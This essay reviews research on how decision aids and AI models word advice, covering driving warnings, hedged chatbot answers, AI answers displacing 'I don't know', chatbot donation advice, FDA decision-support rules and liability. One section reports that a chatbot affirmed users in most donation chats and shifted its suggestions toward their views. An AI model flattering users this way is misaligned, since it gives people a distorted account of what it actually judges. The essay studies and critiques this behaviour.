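The researchers scored compliance by how quickly, how far and for how long a driver slowed or moved over. When drivers had to rely mostly on the in-car messages, compliance averaged 64.8% with commands and 53.2% with notifications, a clearly significant difference.

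The experiment also varied whether drivers had in-car messages, roadside signs describing the same hazards, or both.

| Warnings available | Compliance | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| In-car messages and road signs | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Mostly in-car messages | 59.0% | 8.5 |
| Mostly road signs | 44.3% | 2.7 |
| Few of either | 39.0% | 2.9 |

Drivers who had mostly in-car messages crashed about three times as often as drivers with hardly any warnings. Compliance alone cannot explain this, because drivers who also had road signs complied almost as much and crashed far less. The researchers think drivers with only in-car messages paid too little attention to the road, where cars were overtaking in the left lane. Road signs may have drawn the other drivers' eyes back to the road.

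The evidence that commands were more dangerous than notifications is weaker. Drivers crashed 8.0 times an hour with commands and 6.5 times with notifications, but the difference was not significant. They rated their own driving as slightly less safe with commands, and their speed varied more, though a driver who obeys "reduce speed" will change speed. The crash figures also need some caution because the table above implies an average of about 4.4 crashes an hour, while the comparison of commands and notifications implies about 7.3. A balanced experiment should give the same average both ways.

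The researchers also report that younger women did better with notifications and older women with commands, and they suggest that older women were more used to accepting instructions. But each age group had only eight women. With six factors, each analysis tested 63 effects and combinations of effects, and about three would look significant by chance alone, so the finding is not a good reason to give men and women different warnings.

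In-car messages were sometimes missing in this experiment, but the researchers did not include false ones. A correct command could still be dangerous. "Merge left" is appropriate when a lane is closed, but not while another car is in the left lane, and the command did not mention that the left lane had to be clear.

### Spoken commands on real roads

Kantowitz, Hooey and Simsek expected drivers to obey unnecessary commands less often in real traffic, where mistakes have consequences. The Federal Highway Administration's *Advanced Traveler Information Systems and Commercial Vehicle Operations* (1998) describes how they tested this with 24 drivers on a 30-mile route through Seattle. One experimenter triggered the messages from the back seat, and another sat in front with an emergency brake.

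Drivers signalled a lane change within ten seconds after 87% of the commands and 44% of the notifications about hazards. But the commands were spoken and the notifications appeared on a screen, so some drivers may have read the notifications late or missed them. In the simulator, speech and text had produced similar compliance, but drivers there had to press a button to acknowledge every message.

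For speed limits, the researchers counted any slowing down as compliance, which gave 90% for commands and 56% for notifications. But most drivers were already within the new limit when the message arrived. Of those, about 87% slowed down further after a command, compared with about 46% after a notification, so much of the extra compliance was unnecessary. A driver who reads a speed limit can compare it with the speedometer and see that there is no need to slow down. The spoken command seems to have made people skip that comparison.

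The experimenter in the car also noticed drivers changing lanes abruptly on command without carefully checking that it was safe. This was an informal observation by someone who knew which message the driver had just heard, but it fits the speed data. The researchers advise keeping spoken commands for urgent, high-priority messages.

For directions such as where to turn, drivers responded about equally fast to the two kinds of message, signalling 4.6 seconds after a spoken command and 4.4 seconds after a visual notification. Advance warning of the turn made more difference, cutting the delay from 5.4 seconds to 3.6. When a system can predict an upcoming decision, giving the message earlier may save more time than making it more forceful.

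### Word order and the value of a suggestion

In *Local Danger Warnings for Drivers*, Cao, Mahr and colleagues (2010) kept the description of the obstacle and added an instruction. Their 32 drivers sat in a real car with a simulated road projected onto the windscreen. Every warning gave the obstacle's type, distance and location. In half of the conditions, a voice first said "brake" or "change lanes".

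Without warnings, drivers failed to pass 19.1% of obstacles safely. With warnings, the average fell to 1.4%, and adding an instruction reduced it further. The instruction also reduced drivers' workload, and they liked it.

Almost all of the safety benefit came from the one condition with speech and no picture, where drivers reacted unsafely to 9.0% of obstacles without the instruction and 1.2% with it. In the three conditions with a picture, the published averages imply that only about 0.3% of reactions were unsafe even without the instruction, so adding it could prevent very few unsafe reactions.

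The spoken description was slow because of its word order. In a typical message, "Broken vehicle in 180 metres on the right roadside", the location came last, and drivers could not choose between braking and changing lanes until they heard it. They took about five seconds to react, compared with just over two when the instruction came first. "Right roadside, broken vehicle, 180 metres" would have given them the location early without telling them what to do. Cao and colleagues did not test that version, but they recommend putting the critical information first. When a picture was available, the instruction saved about half a second on braking and an eighth of a second on changing lanes.

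The instructions were always correct and the drivers knew it, so the experiment measured only the benefit side of the break-even rule. Even so, most drivers glanced at the picture before or soon after acting, and they hesitated when there was none. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend always giving the reason with the instruction. A reason lets users check the instruction but does not ensure that they do, as the 1990 aircraft identification experiment showed.

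### What people want from an adviser

Researchers had usually treated advice as a recommendation to choose a particular option. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) compared that kind of advice with recommendations against an option, information about the options, guidance on how to decide, and social support, such as sympathy about how hard the decision was.

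*How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a study in which hundreds of students read about fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for, and rated how satisfied they would be with each kind of advice from a friend. They liked every kind, but consistently preferred information about the options. In a second study, the students imagined asking an expert about business and investment decisions. They again preferred information, but this time they also particularly welcomed a recommendation, especially about investing.

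The difference makes sense because a friend who says "take the second job" may not know what the person cares about, while an investment adviser may know much more than the client about what decides the matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for help might see it as either. The ratings also measure satisfaction with imaginary advice, and people may well be satisfied with advice that leads them to a worse decision. Dalal and Bonaccio suggest that advisers who recommend something should give information along with the recommendation.

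### Questions and explanations in place of recommendations

An AI system can also hold back part of its answer so that the user has to finish the reasoning. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested this with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One version of the system explained why a conclusion did or did not follow. Another used the same material to ask whether the conclusion followed from the reason given. People who got the question spotted flawed statements better than those who got the explanation or no help.

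The system was always right, so a question about a flaw always pointed to a real one. If a system mistakenly displayed a leading question about a sound argument, a reader might find a problem that was not there, because a question still directs attention even though it is softer than a statement.

In three experiments published in 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina studied what people learned while making decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Participants who received a recommendation with an explanation made better choices but showed no measurable learning, even when they had to choose for themselves before seeing the recommendation. Those who received only the explanation and had to work out the answer made better choices and also learned.

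The second of these experiments suggests a limit to making people decide first. Doing so may protect them against a bad answer, as it seems to have done for the intensive care doctors, without making them study good advice. Gajos and Mamykina's participants seem to have learned only when given an explanation that they had to use.

Later work suggests that people can also learn even when they are given the recommendation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. For instance, someone who expects a meal to be healthy because it is low in fat could read why that is not the deciding factor. These explanations improved people's decision-making skills more than standard one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions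 less accurate.

This matters most for novices. The break-even arithmetic supports giving them commands, but a novice who learns nothing from a command will need it again next time. If people use a system every week, it might be reasonable to accept slightly slower decisions at first so that they can check the system later. This reasoning does not apply to a pilot in a stall.

### Hedged answers from language models

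Hedging comes closer to a pure change of wording, because the opening words can change while the answer stays the same. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

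Because a hedge also signals the system's confidence, its value depends on whether it appears in the right places. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 90% of the time and its hedged answers 40% of the time. A user who is right 60% of the time alone, including on the hedged questions, would do best to follow the unhedged answers and ignore the others. That user would be right in

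0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 84%

of cases, compared with 80% for someone who followed every answer.

If the assistant hedges every answer, the hedges carry no information. A user who responds by ignoring all the advice falls back to 60% accuracy, while one who learns to ignore the hedges gets 80%. Blanket caution can therefore make users more sceptical without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

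An experiment comparing advice worded as orders with advice worded as suggestions would need far more people than the driving studies had. If each person judged one wrong answer, it would need about 390 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share who follow that answer.

### When an answer is simply there

Wording may matter less than whether the assistant offers an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong.

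In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically, and some participants also earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. The table shows the results. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two columns.

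| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment by result | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no payment by result | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment by result | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, payment by result | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When people's pay did not depend on their results, the AI's answers raised the share of wrong responses by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 20 from people who would have been right. The AI therefore replaced correct answers that people already had or could have reached, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

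Paying participants by result helped only a little. At these rates, a participant paid this way would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it. In an earlier experiment, participants who were not paid by result rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and at 75.9 when they could consult it.

The advice in these experiments was a short statement about a film. It was a plainly worded status display, since it gave no order and applied no pressure, yet it almost completely displaced people's own judgement. This agrees with the icing and life-support experiments.

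Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare wordings, so their results do not show how much a hedge would have helped. They also made the AI give wrong answers on purpose. People used to an assistant that is usually right may have been following a sensible habit, and a question about a film gave them no sign that this was an exception. Answering "I don't know" to these questions would have prevented the problem more reliably than phrasing the wrong answers politely.

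### Chatbot advisers and a decision about money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision that depends on a person's values, unlike the film questions, which had right answers. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and others decided without discussing it. The full sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

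The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers. It was more likely than they were to share facts about the charity, say what it would give and explain its recommendation. It suggested a specific amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for human advisers. Participants rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing.

Their donations hardly reflected any of this. They averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant. The amount people had in mind before the chat largely predicted what they gave after it.

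The title's claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour is a little too strong. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the data are compatible with the AI lowering donations by as much as £10, a third of the average donation, or raising them by as much as £1.

The effect may have been small partly because the AI adapted to the person it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' average of £35.90. It also affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers. An adviser that states opinions freely but shifts them towards the user's own may sound directive and still have little influence.

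This also makes it risky to judge an assistant's advice from single test questions. A developer who tested only the direct question would have expected the model to press users to give everything away.

The contrast with the film experiments probably has more to do with whether users already had a view than with the style of the advice. People deciding how much to give had a preference, and those in the advice groups had to state it before the chat. Many of the people who were asked about a minor film character's hairstyle had no view to start from. The trauma doctors and the icing pilots differed in the same way.

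### What developers ask of their assistants

Two leading developers have published rules on how chatbots should word advice. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks responses to a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the Spec, the assistant should express uncertainty when that would or should affect what the user does. If a user wants something done in a way that looks mistaken, the assistant should raise its concerns and then respect the user's wishes.

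In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for frank advice suited to the person's situation and criticises answers that are vague to avoid controversy. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking. On contested political questions, Claude should by default keep its opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public.

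Neither company tells its assistant to choose descriptions over recommendations as a general rule. Both allow recommendations and try to limit the harm through honesty about uncertainty and the user's freedom to refuse. The experiments partly support this approach. Well-placed hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers. The freedom to refuse is a weaker safeguard, since nearly everyone in these studies was free to ignore the advice, including the people who got 92% of their answers about films wrong.

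OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer, which fits the film results well. This ranking is hard to apply because the assistant has to recognise the questions it is likely to get wrong. The rules also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models' actual behaviour can differ. OpenAI warns against flattery in its rules, yet its model affirmed the user in most of the donation chats. Some of that may have been proper respect for a personal choice, which is difficult to tell apart from flattery in a conversation about money and values.

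### One question in four phrasings

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "The power was off for six hours last night. Can I still cook the chicken in my fridge?" US food-safety agencies advise throwing away raw meat after four hours in a fridge without power, because by then it may have warmed above about 4 °C. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Phrasing | What it leaves to the user | What could reveal a mistake |
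|---|---|---|
| "Throw the chicken away." | Only whether to obey | Very little, because the reply gives no reason |
| "You might want to throw the chicken away." | How much weight to give a tentative suggestion | Very little, though the user may look for a second opinion |
| "A closed fridge keeps meat safe for about four hours without power." | Comparing four hours with six, and deciding what to do | The length of the power cut, or a thermometer reading |
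| "Do you know whether the fridge stayed below 4 °C?" | Finding the temperature, knowing why it matters, and deciding what to do | The thermometer, if there is one |

The first two replies differ only in wording. The second sounds more respectful but is no easier to check. The user learns that the assistant may be unsure, but not whether the doubt concerns the length of the power cut, the temperature of the fridge or the safety rule itself. The phrase might also just be polite.

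The third reply is a status display. It lets the user correct a false assumption, for example if the power was off for only three hours. It also leaves a step that a tired or distracted reader could get wrong, by remembering "keeps meat safe" and forgetting the number. The fourth reply works well for someone with a fridge thermometer, but it makes anyone else wait for an answer that the assistant could have given at once.

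Suppose the kitchen was freezing and the chicken stayed at 3 °C all night. Throwing it away would be a mistake, but neither the order nor the suggestion gives the user a reason to check the thermometer. The description might, if the user wonders why the limit is four hours, and the question directly prompts them to check. If the assistant makes the opposite mistake and writes "cook the chicken", a user who obeys could become ill. An unexplained order to throw food away needs much less checking than an unexplained order to eat it, because the user risks only the price of the food.

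A fifth reply combines most of the advantages: "Throw the chicken away unless a thermometer shows that the fridge stayed below 4 °C." It is still a command that a user in a hurry can follow without thinking, but it also includes the one fact that would change the advice and where to find it.

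## Responsibility for the decision, in ethics and in regulation

Nearly everyone who asks about the chicken wants to avoid food poisoning, so an assistant can recommend throwing it away without knowing much about the person. Other advice depends on what the person values. An aid with accurate facts can still recommend the wrong treatment for a patient who cares more about comfort than living longer.

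### The value judgement inside a recommendation

The ethical argument for status displays has four premises:

1. To choose an action, a person needs facts about what each option would lead to and a judgement about how good or bad those results would be.
2. A recommendation names one action, so it already contains a judgement of that kind.
3. A description supplies facts and can leave the judgement to the user.
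4. A decision is fully a person's own only if it reflects value judgements that the person accepts.

If all four are true, someone who follows a recommendation without knowing the values behind it has handed over part of the decision, while someone who acts on a description has not. Unlike the arguments about automation bias, this argument applies even to an aid that never makes a mistake.

In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Jannik Zeiser (2024) calls the problem an "attributability gap". He distinguishes attributability (whose decision was it?) from accountability (who is to blame?) and answerability (who can justify it?). The answers can differ, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

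Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. Without it, she would decide for herself how to weigh specialist skills against team spirit and diversity. The software weighs them too, but she can't see exactly how. If she follows its suggestion without understanding what determined it, she formally makes the decision, but it reflects someone else's idea of a good candidate. The software's values may happen to match hers, but Zeiser does not think that is enough, because Susan has to know what the values are and endorse them.

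This is a demanding standard. A doctor who follows a national guideline without studying how its panel weighed side effects would also fall short of it. Zeiser accepts that everyone relies on other people's judgements to some extent, so he suggests attributability comes in degrees. He also leaves open which decisions need to be attributable. Few passengers would mind if a pilot's recovery from a stall reflected an engineer's values, because the pilot and the engineer both want the aircraft to stay in the air.

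A recommendation can reflect values that its designer did not deliberately choose. Zeiser describes software that predicts which treatment other doctors would have chosen for a breast cancer patient and presents the probabilities as recommendations. The recommendations therefore reflect a blend of those doctors' values. The user might learn from an explanation that the patient's age had the largest effect on the result, but not why age should count for so much.

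### Values in descriptions

Zeiser himself qualifies the premise about descriptions, because someone has to decide what an aid measures, which data it learns from and how it sorts the results. He cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because such faces were under-represented in the training data. Although the software only described faces, its developers' choices determined whom it misclassified most often.

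Another of his examples is software that labels a mole "potentially cancerous". The doctor and patient still choose whether to remove the mole, watch it or do nothing. But the software needs a cut-off, and whoever sets it has already weighed missed cancers against false alarms, as with a "high risk" label on a sepsis score. Showing the percentage instead would remove that judgement, but not the judgements that went into the training data.

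The premise is therefore too strong. A description usually leaves more of the value judgements to the user than a recommendation does, but not all of them. Those built into the description may also be harder to notice, because people expect a recommendation to reflect somebody's priorities but may not expect that of a measurement.

### Longer life or fewer side effects

A simple treatment choice shows how much this matters. Suppose a patient can expect to live 30 months with treatment A, which causes constant nausea and fatigue, or 24 months with treatment B, which has few side effects. Let q be the value that the patient places on a month with the side effects, compared with a month without them. Treatment A is better for the patient when

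30q > 24, or q > 0.8

For a patient with q = 0.9, treatment A is worth 27 good months, so it beats B. For a patient with q = 0.6, A is worth only 18, so B is better. Recommending A to both assumes that q is above 0.8, so the recommendation is wrong for the second patient even if the aid's survival estimates are exact.

This also limits the break-even rule, which applies only where there is a correct answer to count as a success. If 60% of patients have a q above 0.8, an aid that always recommends A is "right" for 60% of them. More medical data will not improve that figure, but asking patients what they care about would.

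A status display could give the expected survival and side effects of each treatment and leave q to the patient. The choice of figures still matters. A patient who wants to attend a wedding next summer needs to know the chance of surviving one year, which could be higher with B even though average survival is longer with A. A pianist needs to know whether either drug numbs the fingers, and the display will not include this if the trial did not record it.

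A command display can also leave the value judgement to the patient, as in "Choose A, unless you would give up six months of life to avoid its side effects." This is close to Zeiser's suggestion that users should be able to see or adjust a tool's values. He cites McDougall's proposal for "value-flexible" medical AI, which would adapt its recommendations to the patient's values. The ethical argument is therefore much stronger against recommendations with hidden values than against recommendations in general.

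Who receives the description also matters. Zeiser is mainly concerned with whether the decision belongs to the decision-maker, who in medicine is often the doctor. If a doctor reads the survival figures and chooses A because they would want it themselves, the decision is fully their own but may still be wrong for the patient.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which is meant to keep the judgement with the user. The user supplies the hypotheses, and the aid shows the evidence for and against each without recommending anything.

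For example, a doctor might suspect pneumonia in a breathless patient. The aid could list fever and a cough as evidence for it and a clear chest X-ray as evidence against. The doctor could then ask about heart failure and compare the two diagnoses. Mastrianni and colleagues say this support may fit the way people reason from observations to the most likely explanation, and may reduce overreliance by giving them more control. They also cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency doctors preferred a synthesis of the information to risk scores that could challenge their authority. That study did not test whether the synthesis improved their decisions.

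One objection is that weighing evidence takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw an AI recommendation before making their own initial decision rather than after. This suggests that making people decide first can slow them down without improving their answers, though the participants were not experts and the experiment did not test evaluative AI.

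A more serious objection is that the user may start with the wrong idea. Doctors sometimes show confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports a diagnosis instead of evidence against it. Listing the evidence against each hypothesis should help, but much less if the right hypothesis never occurs to the doctor. If a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, a careful comparison of pneumonia and heart failure will only identify the better of two wrong answers. Time pressure could make this worse. In an experiment by Shiye Cao and colleagues, which Mastrianni and colleagues also review, people with less time were less likely to abandon their initial decision for an AI recommendation.

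An aid could reduce this risk by adding hypotheses of its own. Some similar designs give a recommendation near the end, to confirm or challenge what the user already thinks, but the challenge need not recommend a treatment. For example, the message "The evidence also fits a clot in the lung" would correct the doctor's list without deciding how to weigh the risks of treating the clot. It would still be a status display and, if wrong, could mislead the doctor like any other wrong diagnosis.

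### The FDA's rule on specific advice

In the United States, the form of an aid's advice affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Software that counts as a medical device may need the agency's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
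2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The FDA gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software does not meet Criterion 3 if it gives the professional one particular diagnosis, treatment or preventive measure, or directs them to a particular action. Software that gives a list of options meets the criterion, even if it ranks them. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes how the agency intends to apply the law.

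The FDA's Criterion 3 separates outputs by whether they are specific, not by whether they display a status or a command. A single diagnosis and a single treatment both fail it, while a ranked list of treatments passes.

The FDA gave its reason for this in a 2022 webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, when it published the previous version of its guidance. An official explained that a user is more likely to accept a single output as correct without considering other information. In the life-support experiment, a wrong diagnosis misled 43% of students without any list of actions, which supports treating diagnoses as strictly as directives. The evidence that lists are safer is much weaker. In the 2026 sepsis trial, a single recommendation worked at least as well as either kind of list, and in the radiology experiment, physicians followed a wrong leading diagnosis more often when it came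 in a list.

Lawyers had objected to the 2022 rule from the start. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) argued that Congress could not have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all decision support involves automation, and that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the criticism that developers had to build artificial choices into their tools even when clinical guidelines clearly favoured one option.

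The 2026 revision addresses this with an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. The software still fails Criterion 3, so it legally remains a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers get the same result as from an exemption, but the FDA can withdraw the exception later. They also note that the FDA made the changes without seeking public comment.

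The table shows how the rule applies to some typical outputs for health professionals, assuming the software has no other problem, such as analysing images.

| Output | Kind of display | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Command, low authority | Exempt | Exempt |
| One treatment, the only appropriate option | Command | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
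| One treatment, when others are also appropriate | Command | Device | Device |
| Long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke | Status | Device | Device, rules not enforced |
| Risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours | Status | Device | Device |
| Sepsis alarm | Status | Device | Device |

The 24-hour risk score and the sepsis alarm also fail Criterion 4, because a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that it is unclear how far in the future a predicted event must be before the agency stops treating the prediction as urgent.

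Regulating urgent commands does not ban them, so it is compatible with the icing project's advice to use commands in emergencies. An urgent command may save lives if it is reliable enough, and review before sale lets someone other than the developer check whether it is.

The revision also changed the reasons for the rule. In 2022, the FDA discussed automation bias under Criterion 3 and warned specifically about single outputs, as the copy in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* shows. The new version drops that warning and moves the discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. Under Criterion 3, the FDA now relies only on its reading of the law, under which software with a specific output is not intended to support a professional or provide recommendations. That reading is rather strained, because "consider this antibiotic" is a recommendation in the ordinary sense.

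The exception also depends on a judgement about when only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes the patient's preferences into account. Several plans may be appropriate until those preferences are considered, and perhaps only one afterwards. If so, software that recommended treatment A without first collecting the patient's preferences about side effects should not qualify for the exception, while software that collected them might. The rule would then protect patients' values as well as guard against errors, although the FDA does not give this as a reason.

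### Advice for patients and generative AI

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some of this software. Patients usually have less knowledge to check advice against, so there is a good case for the stricter rule.

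The agency's public position on chatbots sounds more relaxed. MeriTalk quotes Commissioner Marty Makary on tools that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google": "we're not going to outrun that lion". But a chatbot may provide information in one sentence and recommend a drug in the next, so it is hard to classify a whole product as one that simply provides information.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of assessing risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale resembles the degree of automation. The second would treat a wrong dose of insulin as a more serious error than an unnecessary instruction to throw away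 chicken. A rule based only on the form of the advice cannot distinguish the two errors.

### Liability for following or overriding advice

The FDA's guidance determines which software the agency oversees but does not determine who is liable when a patient is harmed. Some doctors in the trauma experiment worried about the legal consequences of going against a recorded recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues call for clear policies on responsibility and liability before hospitals adopt such tools.

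A simple model shows how this worry could change decisions. Suppose that following wrong advice and overriding correct advice would each cause the same harm, H, to the patient. The doctor also expects a legal cost of F after following wrong advice and O after overriding correct advice. If p is the probability, in the doctor's opinion, that the advice is wrong, following it has the lower expected cost when

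p(H + F) < (1 − p)(H + O)

With no legal costs, the doctor should follow the advice whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If overriding correct advice carries a legal cost as large as the harm (O = H), and following wrong advice carries none, the doctor does best to follow the advice unless the chance that it is wrong exceeds two thirds. A doctor who is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong would therefore have a reason to follow it anyway. If the courts were instead harsher on doctors who followed a machine, doctors would have a reason to reject some advice that they thought was probably right.

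Status displays might reduce this pressure, because a doctor who reads "high risk of bleeding" and decides against a transfusion has not disobeyed an instruction. But the record would still show the warning, and a lawyer could ask why the doctor ignored it.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument about performance, because a hospital cannot easily test a model on thousands of patients and an individual doctor can't.

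However, moving liability to the developer would not close Zeiser's attributability gap. Even if the developer paid for every error in its survival estimates, someone would still have to ask the patient about side effects. A doctor who didn't ask could rely on correct estimates and still recommend treatment A to a patient who would have preferred B, and the developer would owe nothing.
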